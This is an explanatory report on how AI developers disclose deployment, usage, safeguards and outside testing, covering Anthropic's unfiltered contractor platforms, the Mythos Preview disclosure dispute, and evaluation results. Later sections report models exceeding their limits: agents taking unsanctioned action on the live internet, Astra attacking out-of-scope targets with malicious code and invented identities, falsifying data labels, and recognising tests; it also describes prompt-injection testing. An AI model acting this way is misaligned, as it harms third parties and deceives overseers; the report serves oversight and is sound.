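The paper doesn't estimate the staff time required, and it acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers. It argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published record could expose them later. But a developer can also be wrong about its own safeguards, as Anthropic was in February.

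### Contractors and the missing filters

AI companies hire contractors to rate a model's answers and to try to make it misbehave. These contractors are neither staff nor customers, so a developer can easily overlook them when it lists who has access. In its August report, quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Filters against biological weapons did not run on those platforms for eleven months. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that time, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

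The fault came from a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers, so Anthropic's ordinary review process could not find the problem. The company had left vetting to outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even a person with basic training who wanted to make a known weapon. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

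Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same systems, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations involved information with both harmless and dangerous uses.

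This is reassuring but not conclusive, because human reviewers relied on Sonnet 5 to find the dangerous conversations and would probably not have seen one that it missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar faults exist.

The company now rates the February risk as "low" instead of "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post on the report's security content, describes this as a retroactive change to the rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links the separate rise in the misalignment rating to the cybersecurity incidents, so the missing filters explain only the correction to the weapons rating.

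In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. According to The Next Web, nobody took model weights or accessed customer data.

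In both cases, an accurate description of the main product's filters would have misled a reader about the contractors' route. A card could list every route and state, for each, whether filters and logging are on and when the company last tested them.

### Selected partners and the dispute over Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme in which partners used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company had by then probably broken its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

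Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff got the model. It required Anthropic to publish a discussion of a model's effect on the latest risk report in two situations. The first was when Anthropic publicly deployed a model that it determined was "significantly more capable" than those in that report. The second was when Anthropic determined that a model it had deployed internally "could pose significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models", and it then had 30 days to publish. At a minimum, this second category included models that Anthropic was deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

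Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, the day of the announcement. The critic considers the complaint about partners the stronger one. Many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks by then, and Anthropic appears in its system card to treat the April release as the kind of deployment that triggers the rule. The critic argues that if a release to a few dozen organisations was public, the earlier release to major technology companies was public too, so the discussion came weeks late.

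The complaint about internal use is less certain. If Anthropic had decided on 24 February that the model was in scope, its deadline would have been 25 March. The company met the deadline only if it decided this after 8 March, or never had to decide. Version 3.0 set no date for the decision, so a company could in principle delay the deadline by deciding later.

The parties could also disagree about the meaning of "significant". Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". A very low risk doesn't qualify if "significant" refers to the absolute level, but it might if it refers to the increase. When the critic put the question to Claude Opus 4.6, its answer was that there was a strong case that Anthropic should have treated the model as in scope. The critic found that conclusion too strong and called the matter unclear.

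Other forum users replied, and none said they spoke for Anthropic. One thought "public deployment" naturally means access for ordinary members of the public, and that the card's wording might be left over from an earlier card or a planned general release. Another answered that Anthropic itself had cited the rule on public deployment as its reason for publishing. A third was tired of commitments that sound broad but turn out to be narrow when someone tries to enforce them.

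On this evidence, the complaint about partners is credible but depends on a term the policy left undefined. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle the complaint about internal use, though three dates would have made it much easier to judge. The date of first internal use is public and the date of first outside access is known only roughly, but the date the company decided whether the model was in scope is missing.

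Anthropic revised its rules on single-model updates in May, but version 3.4 still doesn't define "publicly deploy". The 30 days still begin when Anthropic makes its determination, and there is still no deadline for making one. As a safeguard, each risk report must review decisions since the previous report to deploy in-scope models internally, but this review could come months after staff began using the model.

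### Two configurations of one model

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. One programme relaxes the biology filters for life scientists. At release, a second programme, for cybersecurity, was due "in the near future".

Every customer on the Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, which scans software for flaws and suggests repairs. A company can therefore benefit from the less restricted model without joining a vetting programme, but only through a tool that proposes changes for a person to review.

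Anthropic tested different versions for different purposes. Besides Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it tested a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer can appear less capable than it is. Whether a result also applies to another version depends on what the test measured.

| Test | Version tested | What it implies for Fable 5.1 | What it implies for Mythos 5.1 |
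|---|---|---|---|
| Experts plan attacks with biological or chemical weapons | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version | An upper estimate, since filters and refusals should reduce the help | An upper estimate, since the released model may refuse |
| Design of RNA sequences | Mythos 5.1 | The same ability, but filters may block its use | Applies directly |
| Responses to harmful requests | Mythos 5.1 | Covers the model's own refusals; filters add another check | Applies directly |
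| Audit for misaligned behaviour | Mythos 5.1 | Applies unless another model takes over the answer | Applies directly |
| Search for ways around the cybersecurity filters | Fable 5.1 | Applies directly: no critical weakness found | Does not apply where Anthropic has relaxed those filters |
| Harmless requests blocked by the cybersecurity filters | Fable 5.1 | Fewer than with Fable 5 at launch | Does not apply where Anthropic has relaxed those filters |

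If Mythos 5.1 can't design a new pathogen, neither can Fable 5.1, which is the same weights with extra filters. But a success with Mythos 5.1 doesn't show that a member of the public could repeat it with Fable 5.1, because a filter might block the request. Results about the filters apply only to people whose requests are filtered, so the lack of a known critical weakness in Fable 5.1's filters is no reason to worry less about a vetted customer who uses the model without them.

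The card is not fully consistent, so readers have to check the details. In the summary of its findings on weapons and autonomy, Anthropic says it ran all the section's evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it says several of the biology scores came from an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. A hospital laboratory that Anthropic has vetted would want to know which description applies to its account.

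Fallback complicates access further, because a different model answers when certain filters detect a risky request. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writes that a very broad range of biology questions to Fable 5 went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A student who asked Fable 5 about viruses might therefore have received an answer from Opus 4.8, and Fable 5's accuracy scores and alignment results would not apply to that answer. The card for the 5.1 models includes a section on how fallback affects behaviour.

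When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, it also had a safeguard that users could not see. The safeguard made the model less useful for building frontier language models, for instance when someone asked for help with the systems that train them. Anthropic justified this by saying that recent models can speed up their own development, and noted that its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. Users could see when the model's other filters, such as those for biology and cybersecurity, took effect.

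Anthropic soon replaced the hidden safeguard with one that sends the request to an Opus model. According to the card's changelog, Anthropic updated the card to match on 11 June and removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard. While the hidden safeguard was in place, a researcher who tested Fable 5 on AI development could have measured a deliberately weakened model and mistaken the result for its real ability. That researcher can at least use the changelog to see which tests to repeat.

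The same question about tests and access applies to OpenAI's Astra models. OpenAI introduced tighter limits on cybersecurity help with GPT-6.2 Astra, which also did much better than GPT-6 Astra in the company's test on browser flaws. Readers need to know whether the limits were active during that test to judge what an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber could do. If they were not, the result describes the model's underlying ability, which is a better guide to what customers with fewer restrictions, or attackers who get past the limits, could do.

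### Partner clouds and open weights

Natural20, a newsletter, lists cloud marketplaces among the routes to Fable 5. A customer on such a route may have a contract with the cloud provider rather than with Anthropic, and the provider may hold the account records. Mowshowitz reports that to use Fable 5, customers had to let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days. To assess the safeguards against misuse on a cloud route, a reader would need to know whether the same condition applies there, who can examine the retained data and who can close an account.

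A developer has much less control over a model once its weights can be downloaded. Anyone with suitable computers can run it without the developer's filters or logs, and can retrain it to refuse fewer requests. For much the same reason, Anthropic's policy treats stolen weights as a risk separate from misuse of its products.

Tests of a filtered app are therefore of little use for judging an open model. Tests of a helpful-only version, like the one Anthropic used in its weapons tests, better indicate what people could do with an open model after retraining it. The timing of those tests also matters more than it does for a hosted model, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic could close the contractors' unauthorised route to the model on the day it found out.

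## Where outside organisations use the model

A model's deployment footprint has seven main fields, and no single party holds the data for all of them.

| Field | What a reader could decide with it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Products built on the model | Whether two tools share a model, so that one fault would affect both | The downstream developers; the model's developer sees their accounts but not always their products |
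| Largest customers | Whom to warn first about a serious fault | The developer for direct customers; cloud providers and resellers for the rest |
| Sectors | Whether a banking or health regulator should examine the model | Partly the developer, from account details or the content of requests |
| Countries | Which languages and legal systems the safety tests should cover | Whoever runs the service, from billing or network addresses |
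| Government contracts | Which agency to question about its oversight of the model | The agency and the contractor, with some public records |
| Consumer and enterprise shares | Whether a study of consumer chats describes most of the use | The developer and its cloud partners, each for its own customers |
| Volume | How many failures a given failure rate implies | Whoever runs the model |

A list of products that use the model would help a hospital that buys triage software from one vendor and letter-writing software from another. If both run on the same model, a bad update could disrupt both at once, and staff couldn't rely on one to check the other. The hospital can ask its own vendors, but a health ministry that wants to know how many hospitals are in this position would need a list covering the whole sector.

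Most of these fields also depend on a choice of unit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Report Shows Soaring Enterprise AI Adoption* gives an estimate from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic earns 40% of enterprise spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The article then presents the combined 88% as a share of usage, which can differ a lot from spending. If Anthropic charges more per request than Google, its share of requests is smaller than its share of spending. A regulator who wants to know which company's faults would reach the most people needs the share of requests.

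### The Transparency Index's questions on use

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on twelve questions in this area, five on usage data and seven on impact. The Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford (Stanford CRFM) publishes the evidence behind each score. The results below come from Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, and *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3. Both models date from the spring of 2025.

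| Question | What earns the point | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usage data** | | | |
| Channels with usage data | The top five channels from which the developer has usage data | Yes | No |
| Amount of usage | Queries per month on each channel, to one significant figure | No | No |
| Categories of use | A dataset that sorts queries into categories | Yes | No |
| Retention and deletion | A policy that also covers training data | No | Yes |
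| Countries | Country-level statistics, even if incomplete | Yes | No |
| **Impact** | | | |
| The developer's own products | The top five that use the model | Yes | Yes |
| Outside products | The top five, or a statement that the developer lacks the data | No | No |
| Users of the developer's products | Monthly active users of each, to one significant figure | No | No |
| Consumer and enterprise shares | Percentages of queries or revenue | No | No |
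| Largest enterprise customers | The top five, or a statement that the developer lacks the data | No | No |
| Government contracts | The five largest, except any whose existence is confidential | No | No |
| Benefits | Any quantitative assessment based on real-world use | Yes | No |

In 2025, Wan and colleagues dropped the question in earlier editions about which market sectors a model affected, and asked about the products and customers instead.

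Across the 13 companies, the average was 25% for usage data and 29% for impact.

| Company | Usage data (out of 5) | Impact (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 5 | 6 |
| IBM | 4 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 5 |
| Midjourney | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |

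Two companies account for much of the total. Without IBM and Writer, the averages fall to about 13% and 18%.

Writer got a perfect score for usage data, even though no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. The scoring rules probably explain this. A company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that has it, and Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer both lacked key information about how intensively their customers used their models. Such an admission deserves some credit, because it directs a regulator to someone who may know. But crediting it weakens Wan and colleagues' inference that disclosure after release is mostly a matter of organisational choice, which they base on the fact that some companies disclose nearly everything and others almost nothing. If part of Writer's score is for saying that it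 doesn't know, the score is poor evidence that OpenAI or Google could publish actual usage figures as easily.

Anthropic's point for distribution channels is also generous, because the question was about channels from which the developer has usage data. According to Stanford CRFM, the answer listed Claude.ai, Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI as the only channels for Claude 4. This shows where customers could get the model, but not what Anthropic can see of their activity on Amazon's or Google's platform.

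The point for benefits is based on a single customer. Rising Academies, which runs a tutoring service in several African countries, reported that it had reached more than 150,000 students and improved learning by 0.3 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a student from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. That is a substantial benefit if the estimate is right, but Anthropic chose the case, and it has no bearing on how the model performs in a bank or a ministry. For the same question, OpenAI offered test results, including 20% fewer major errors than an earlier model on difficult tasks. The scorers wanted evidence from real use, so they rejected these results.

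### Studies of what people do with the models

Outside their system cards, Anthropic and OpenAI have published large studies of use. Most of them classify tasks, and few identify organisations.

Anthropic's main tool for studying how people use Claude is Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Analysts see the descriptions and each group's size, so without reading anyone's conversation they can learn, for example, that many people are debugging websites. The original study covered one million consumer conversations.

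The Anthropic Economic Index applies this method to work by matching conversations with a standard list of the tasks that make up each occupation. The September 2025 edition included a million conversations from the consumer app and a million exchanges from Anthropic's own API. It ranked countries by their share of global use and by use per person.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues, also from September 2025. They used automated classifiers on about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts and found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. The study left out the API and the business versions of ChatGPT, where most use is presumably for work, so that figure can't describe OpenAI's business as a whole.

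The table shows which traffic each study covers. A dash means there is no confirmed answer.

| Publication | Sample | Consumer app | Developer's own API | Partner clouds | Business subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio study, 2024 | One million conversations | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic Index, September 2025 | One million conversations and one million API exchanges | Yes | Yes | No | No |
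| *How People Use ChatGPT*, September 2025 | About 1.1 million conversations | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's enterprise report, December 2025 | Combined data from over a million business customers, and a survey of 9,000 workers | No | Yes | – | Yes |

These studies are good evidence about what tasks people use the model for, but much weaker evidence about who uses it and where. A teachers' union could use them to see whether people mostly ask for lesson plans or for help with marking. But if 5% of conversations concern medicine, the users could be doctors writing notes, students revising for exams or patients worried about a rash, and a health regulator would respond differently to each. API use is even harder to place, since the developer may see a request to summarise a document without knowing which product sent it.

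### Business figures

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) comes closer to describing organisations. It draws on aggregated, de-identified data from more than a million business customers. According to LeadDev's *OpenAI report* (2025), OpenAI's researchers also surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises. The survey covered fewer than one in 10,000 of OpenAI's business customers, and its results may not hold for a small firm with few accounts.

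The main results are growth rates. OpenAI found that ChatGPT messages had grown eightfold in a year and that the average organisation's API use of reasoning tokens, which a model produces while it works on an answer, had grown 320-fold. OpenAI's reasoning models were new a year earlier, so the starting point was probably very low. An organisation that went from 1,000 tokens a day to 320,000 would show the same growth as one that went from a million to 320 million, but would depend on the model far less. heise online's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* also criticises OpenAI for linking the hours that workers save to the "credits" they use, because outsiders can't verify what a credit measures.

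According to PYMNTS, the report lists the United Kingdom and Germany among the largest markets for ChatGPT Enterprise outside the United States by number of customers, and Japan as having the most corporate API customers.

Google has published figures on usage volume. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini API requests more than double in five months* reports that requests rose from 35 billion to 85 billion. It also cites Google's count of eight million Gemini Enterprise subscribers at 1,500 companies, an average of about 5,300 per company. Google scored no points for usage data in the 2025 Index, though it probably had the numbers. Companies seem more willing to publish such figures when they show growth.

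Nearly all of these numbers are for a company or a product rather than a single model. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that ChatGPT served more than 800 million people a week, but the app has offered several models at once. The figure would therefore give little more than an upper limit on how many people a fault in one of them could have reached through the app.

### Government contracts

Outside the developer's own disclosures, procurement records are the best source on government use. USAspending.gov lists US federal awards with the agency, recipient and amount, and many other countries publish similar records. A journalist can use them to find which agency to ask about its AI systems.

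The records omit classified purchases. When an agency buys through a reseller, the records list the reseller as the recipient, and the description may mention only software licences. Contracts rarely specify which version of a model the agency will use, and they may not mention filters.

A contract's value can also be misleading. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1. An agency that accepted could have thousands of staff using the model every day, yet its contract would come last in the ranking by value that the Transparency Index requires. The number of staff with access would better measure the government's dependence than the price. Anthropic declined to name its five largest contracts for the Index. Stanford CRFM prints the refusal next to links to the company's announcements about that offer and about an agreement with the British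 government.

### Mapping dependencies with Ecosystem Graphs

In *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), Bommasani and colleagues proposed recording where a model is used by mapping a network of datasets, models and applications, with links showing which depend on which. For instance, a link from GPT-4 to Microsoft's Bing records that the search engine relies on the model. Each item also has an entry listing details such as the organisation responsible and the licence. By March 2023, the researchers had documented 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations, with 356 links between them.

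The network shows which organisations depend on a model indirectly. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models leaks confidential text. Someone could follow the links from that model to a customer-service product built on it, and then to an insurer that bought the product. The insurer might never have dealt with the developer, so it would not appear on any list of the developer's customers. The insurer could also follow the links in reverse to check whether two of its suppliers rely on the same model.

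Bommasani and colleagues could include a link in their map only if someone had disclosed it publicly, so a missing link doesn't mean that a product is independent. A product that sends a model ten requests a day also looks the same as one that sends ten million, because the links don't record volume. Some products now switch between models from one request to the next, which makes a fixed link out of date almost immediately.

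Open models add another difficulty, because developers often build one on another without recording it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, but developers rarely disclosed in any standard form whether they had trained a model on another model's output or feedback. Without this disclosure, an organisation that downloads a model can't tell whether the model's refusal behaviour or weaknesses come from an earlier one.

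### Why a developer may not know its own footprint

When customers buy through a reseller, the developer may see one large account that serves thousands of organisations. On 19 August, IBM (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI to build products for financial services, government, telecommunications and retail. If IBM manages those customers' contracts and accounts, it will know more than OpenAI about which banks and ministries use the models. Cloud partners that hold the account records will also know more than the developer about who its users are.

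Limits on data retention reduce what a developer can learn from its own servers. Stanford CRFM records that OpenAI told the Index it kept API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days unless the law required longer. Customers of some services could ask OpenAI to retain nothing, and administrators of business accounts could set shorter periods. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* quotes the documentation for watsonx, IBM's AI platform, which states that the company "does not monitor or log foundation model input". A law firm that needs to protect its clients' secrets has a reason to choose such a product.

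Retention limits explain some gaps in disclosure better than others. A developer that doesn't keep conversations can't go back and work out what share of last year's requests concerned medicine. But it still has to count requests or tokens to charge for them, and it can keep those counts after deleting the text, so it should be able to publish its total volume. It could also classify requests as they arrive and keep only the totals for each topic.

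Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open models often have no practical way to monitor what others do with them. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one download can supply a service with a million users, while an automated testing system may download the same model every night without serving any. Some developers set rules for use instead, but only 106 of the 500 models in the study came with an acceptable use policy, and such a policy is hard to enforce when the developer can't see violations.

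### What partial monitoring can show

A developer that monitors only part of its traffic may still publish a count of the misuse it found, but that count can mean little by itself. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a model, the developer monitors 70 million of them, and its reviewers confirm 7 cases of misuse.

That is one case per 10 million monitored conversations. If misuse were equally common in the other 30 million, they would contain about 3 more cases, for a total of 10. Even under that assumption, the estimate is rough because 7 is a small number. A long-run average of anywhere from about 3 to 14 cases a day could plausibly produce 7 on a given day, so we would expect between 1 and 6 cases in the unmonitored conversations.

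The larger problem is the assumption that monitored and unmonitored traffic are alike. Someone who plans to misuse a model has a reason to look for a route without monitoring, which would make misuse more common there. But the unmonitored traffic might come mostly from law firms and hospitals that have negotiated strict privacy terms, and they might misuse the model less than the public does. Monitoring may also miss misuse in the traffic it covers.

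Two unknowns capture these possibilities. Let *s* be the share of misuse that the monitoring detects, and let *k* be the rate of misuse in unmonitored conversations divided by the rate in monitored ones. The estimated total is then

(7 ÷ *s*) × (1 + *k* × 30/70).

| | No misuse in unmonitored traffic (*k* = 0) | The same rate (*k* = 1) | Ten times the rate (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every case (*s* = 1) | 7 | 10 | 37 |
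| Monitoring detects half (*s* = 0.5) | 14 | 20 | 74 |

The 7 confirmed cases are consistent with every number in the table. The developer can estimate *s* by planting test cases in monitored traffic and counting how many its reviewers catch. But it can't learn *k* from monitored conversations, however many it has, because *k* depends on conversations it hasn't seen.

A random check of the unmonitored conversations would help, but it would have to be very large. Suppose an auditor checked 3 million of the 30 million unmonitored conversations with a perfect detector and found no misuse. The auditor could then rule out, with about 95% confidence, rates above one case per million, or 30 cases in the full 30 million. That limit is ten times the rate in the monitored traffic and would only just exclude the last column of the table.

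Because Anthropic's filters for contractors were missing, 133 million exchanges also went unlogged, and no count of misuse among ordinary customers could have shown what happened in them. A developer that publishes a count of misuse cases should also give the share of traffic it monitored on each access route and estimate how many cases its monitoring misses. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a fall from 7 cases to 5 reflects less misuse or less monitoring.

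### Objections to naming customers

Anthropic told the Index that it could not disclose its largest customers, its largest government contracts or the split between consumers and enterprises. It also declined to share usage figures for outside products built on Claude, saying it was "unclear how this relates to AI safety".

This is a reasonable challenge for some fields. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon is more likely to open a small account than to work through one of the five largest customers, so a list of those five would reveal little about deliberate misuse. The list would be more useful for judging the risk of accidents. If three of the five were banks that used the model to approve payments, a fault in the model could disrupt payments at all three at once, and a financial regulator would want to know about that risk in advance. Volume and monitoring coverage are more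 closely related to misuse, as the example above shows, and a company can publish both without naming anyone.

Customer confidentiality is the most common reason for withholding names. A contract may forbid the developer to identify the customer, and a company may not want its rivals to know which tools it uses. The developer can ask for consent, and Anthropic already publishes case studies of more than 50 businesses on its website. But satisfied customers are the most likely to agree, so a list based on consent alone will give too favourable a picture. The developer could reduce this bias by stating how many of its five largest customers agreed to be named and giving the sector of each one that did not. If a sector has only two or three large firms, as aircraft manufacturing does, naming it can identify the customer, so the developer would need to use a broader category.

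Competition is a stronger objection to some disclosures than to others. A rival that learned the names of a developer's five largest customers could try to win them over. Publishing the list a year late would make it less useful to competitors, but also to anyone who wanted to warn customers about a current fault. Volume is less sensitive. The Index accepts one significant figure, so "50 million queries a month" could mean anything from 45 to 55 million. Google's and OpenAI's announcements suggest that they don't consider all such totals secret.

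Limiting a list to five customers reduces the developer's work, and Wan and colleagues adopted limits of this kind partly after talking with companies. The list is more informative when use is concentrated, since five customers might send 80% of the requests or only 3%. The developer could publish the five customers' combined share even if it withheld their names.

The risk of exposing targets deserves the most weight. An attacker who knows which model a water company relies on can study that model's weaknesses or hide instructions in documents the company is likely to process. Some of this information is already public in case studies and job advertisements, but that does not justify publishing a complete list of the power stations and military units that use a model. A developer could publish a range for each sector and give the names to a regulator.

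Companies already use ranges for other sensitive counts. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* gives the number of US national security requests for the second half of 2025 as a range, because the government requires companies to report them that way. If a developer reported 0 to 249 customers among water companies, though, readers couldn't tell whether it had none or 200. Narrower ranges at the low end, such as 0, 1 to 9 and 10 to 49, would show whether a sector had begun to depend on the model without helping an attacker identify any one company.

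## Outside testers, reviewers and consulted groups

Developers depend on outsiders for some of the evidence in a system card, but "external experts" can mean any of four groups. Contracted testers examine the model at the developer's request. Government institutes, such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models, but they work for a government and can choose their own questions. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the developer's argument that a risk is low, perhaps without running any tests. Consulted groups, such as a nurses' union or a parents' association, represent people whom the model affects.

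Readers who confuse these roles may mistake a tester's failure to break a model's filters for an endorsement of the company's overall risk rating, or assume that a reviewer who accepted the rating also tested the filters.

### What a card should state

| What to state | Contracted tester | Government institute | Reviewer | Consulted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The firm or research group | The institute and any partner agencies | The organisation | The organisation, or a description if members need privacy |
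| Version | The checkpoint (saved copy of the model) and its date | The same | The draft of the risk report | The product or plan that members saw |
| Safeguards | On or off, for each test | The same | Those that the argument relies on | Those that members tried |
| Length and depth of access | Days of testing; access to the model's reasoning | The same | Unredacted text, supporting data, answers to questions | Meetings, and time to prepare |
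| Payment | Fees and free computing | Any support in kind | Fees and financial interests | Fees, expenses and donations |
| Right to publish | Who can edit or block the results | The same, plus national security limits | Who can edit or block the review | Whether the group can publish its own account |
| Main findings | Results, with the tester's caveats | The same | A verdict on each main claim | What members asked for |
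| Disagreements | Results that the developer interprets differently | The same | Claims that the reviewer rejects | Objections that remain |
| Changes | Fixes, and whether anyone tested them again | The same | Corrections to the report | Requests accepted and refused |

Several recent cards name their testers, which lets readers look for the tester's own account. To judge a result, readers also need to know how the test was run, and the GPT-6 Astra card includes some of these details. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems against attacks, tried to redirect the model with instructions hidden in content it was processing. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and states that this version of Astra had its safeguards on. A bank that didn't know this might wrongly expect the safeguards to reduce the rate further.

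SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran its capability tests with OpenAI's filters off. Astra scored 57.8% on one of them, VCT, but this score leaves out any questions the model refused. For example, a model that refused 40 of 100 questions and answered 35 of the other 60 correctly would score about 58%, but only 35% if refusals counted as wrong answers.

Government institutes also test model versions that customers can't buy. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July, using several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, but neither was on sale in the configuration tested. The incident is a serious warning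 for laboratories that run such configurations, but it doesn't show how often the commercial versions would do the same.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment, and OpenAI published that caveat.

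A paid tester that hopes for another contract has a reason to phrase bad news gently, though payment doesn't make its results wrong. OpenAI doesn't mention payment in its passages on Gray Swan, SecureBio and Apollo, so readers might mistake paid work for an unpaid check, or suspect a conflict of interest when the tester wasn't paid.

The right to publish affects which results readers see. If a developer can block publication, three favourable reports could be all that it commissioned or the best three of ten.

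Readers also need to know what happened after a tester found a problem. If a tester got past a filter and the card doesn't mention a fix, the released model may still have the weakness. If the developer fixed the weakness but no outside tester checked the fix, readers have only the developer's word that it works.

### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI built a new test for Astra after models had attacked real open-source software projects. The model received a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The test checked whether Astra would respond with a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that other people will later install. Other language models simulated the internet and all the tools, so Astra couldn't do real harm.

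According to OpenAI's card, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the developers and made legitimate contributions to gain their trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Clear instructions seem to prevent most of this behaviour, provided customers know to write them.

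OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these details. But the card opens with seven points that OpenAI calls the most important things to know about the launch's safety, and UK AISI's finding isn't among them. One of the seven is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope.

UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the card. On its blog, it summarises the finding as Astra attempting such attacks in simulations "more frequently than previous OpenAI models". In its section on the test, OpenAI doesn't compare Astra with any earlier model, although most of the card's other alignment results include such a comparison. The section also omits whether the filters were on, how long UK AISI had access, and whether OpenAI could have blocked publication.

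OpenAI may not have had this comparison when the card came out. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, and the comparison may come from those later runs. The card's change log had no entry on the new result as of 29 September, but that was only a day after UK AISI's post.

The comparison still matters because one of OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure that the models were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. Astra may have learned to avoid some kinds of forbidden targets but not others.

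Astra may also have recognised that UK AISI's targets were fake. UK AISI found that it often considered this possibility and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, its behaviour in the test is much less worrying. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted outside their permitted limits. A customer deciding whether to let Astra work unattended should see both results.

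### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR's work for Anthropic shows that reviewers can find things testers can't. METR (2025) reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage, and METR (2026) then reviewed its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in the February risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it didn't think Anthropic had shown this.

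Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Because it treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, it concluded that the model couldn't automate research in those either. Most of Anthropic's own autonomy tests had become too easy to settle the question, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic followed up on the survey, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people initially chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company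 that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

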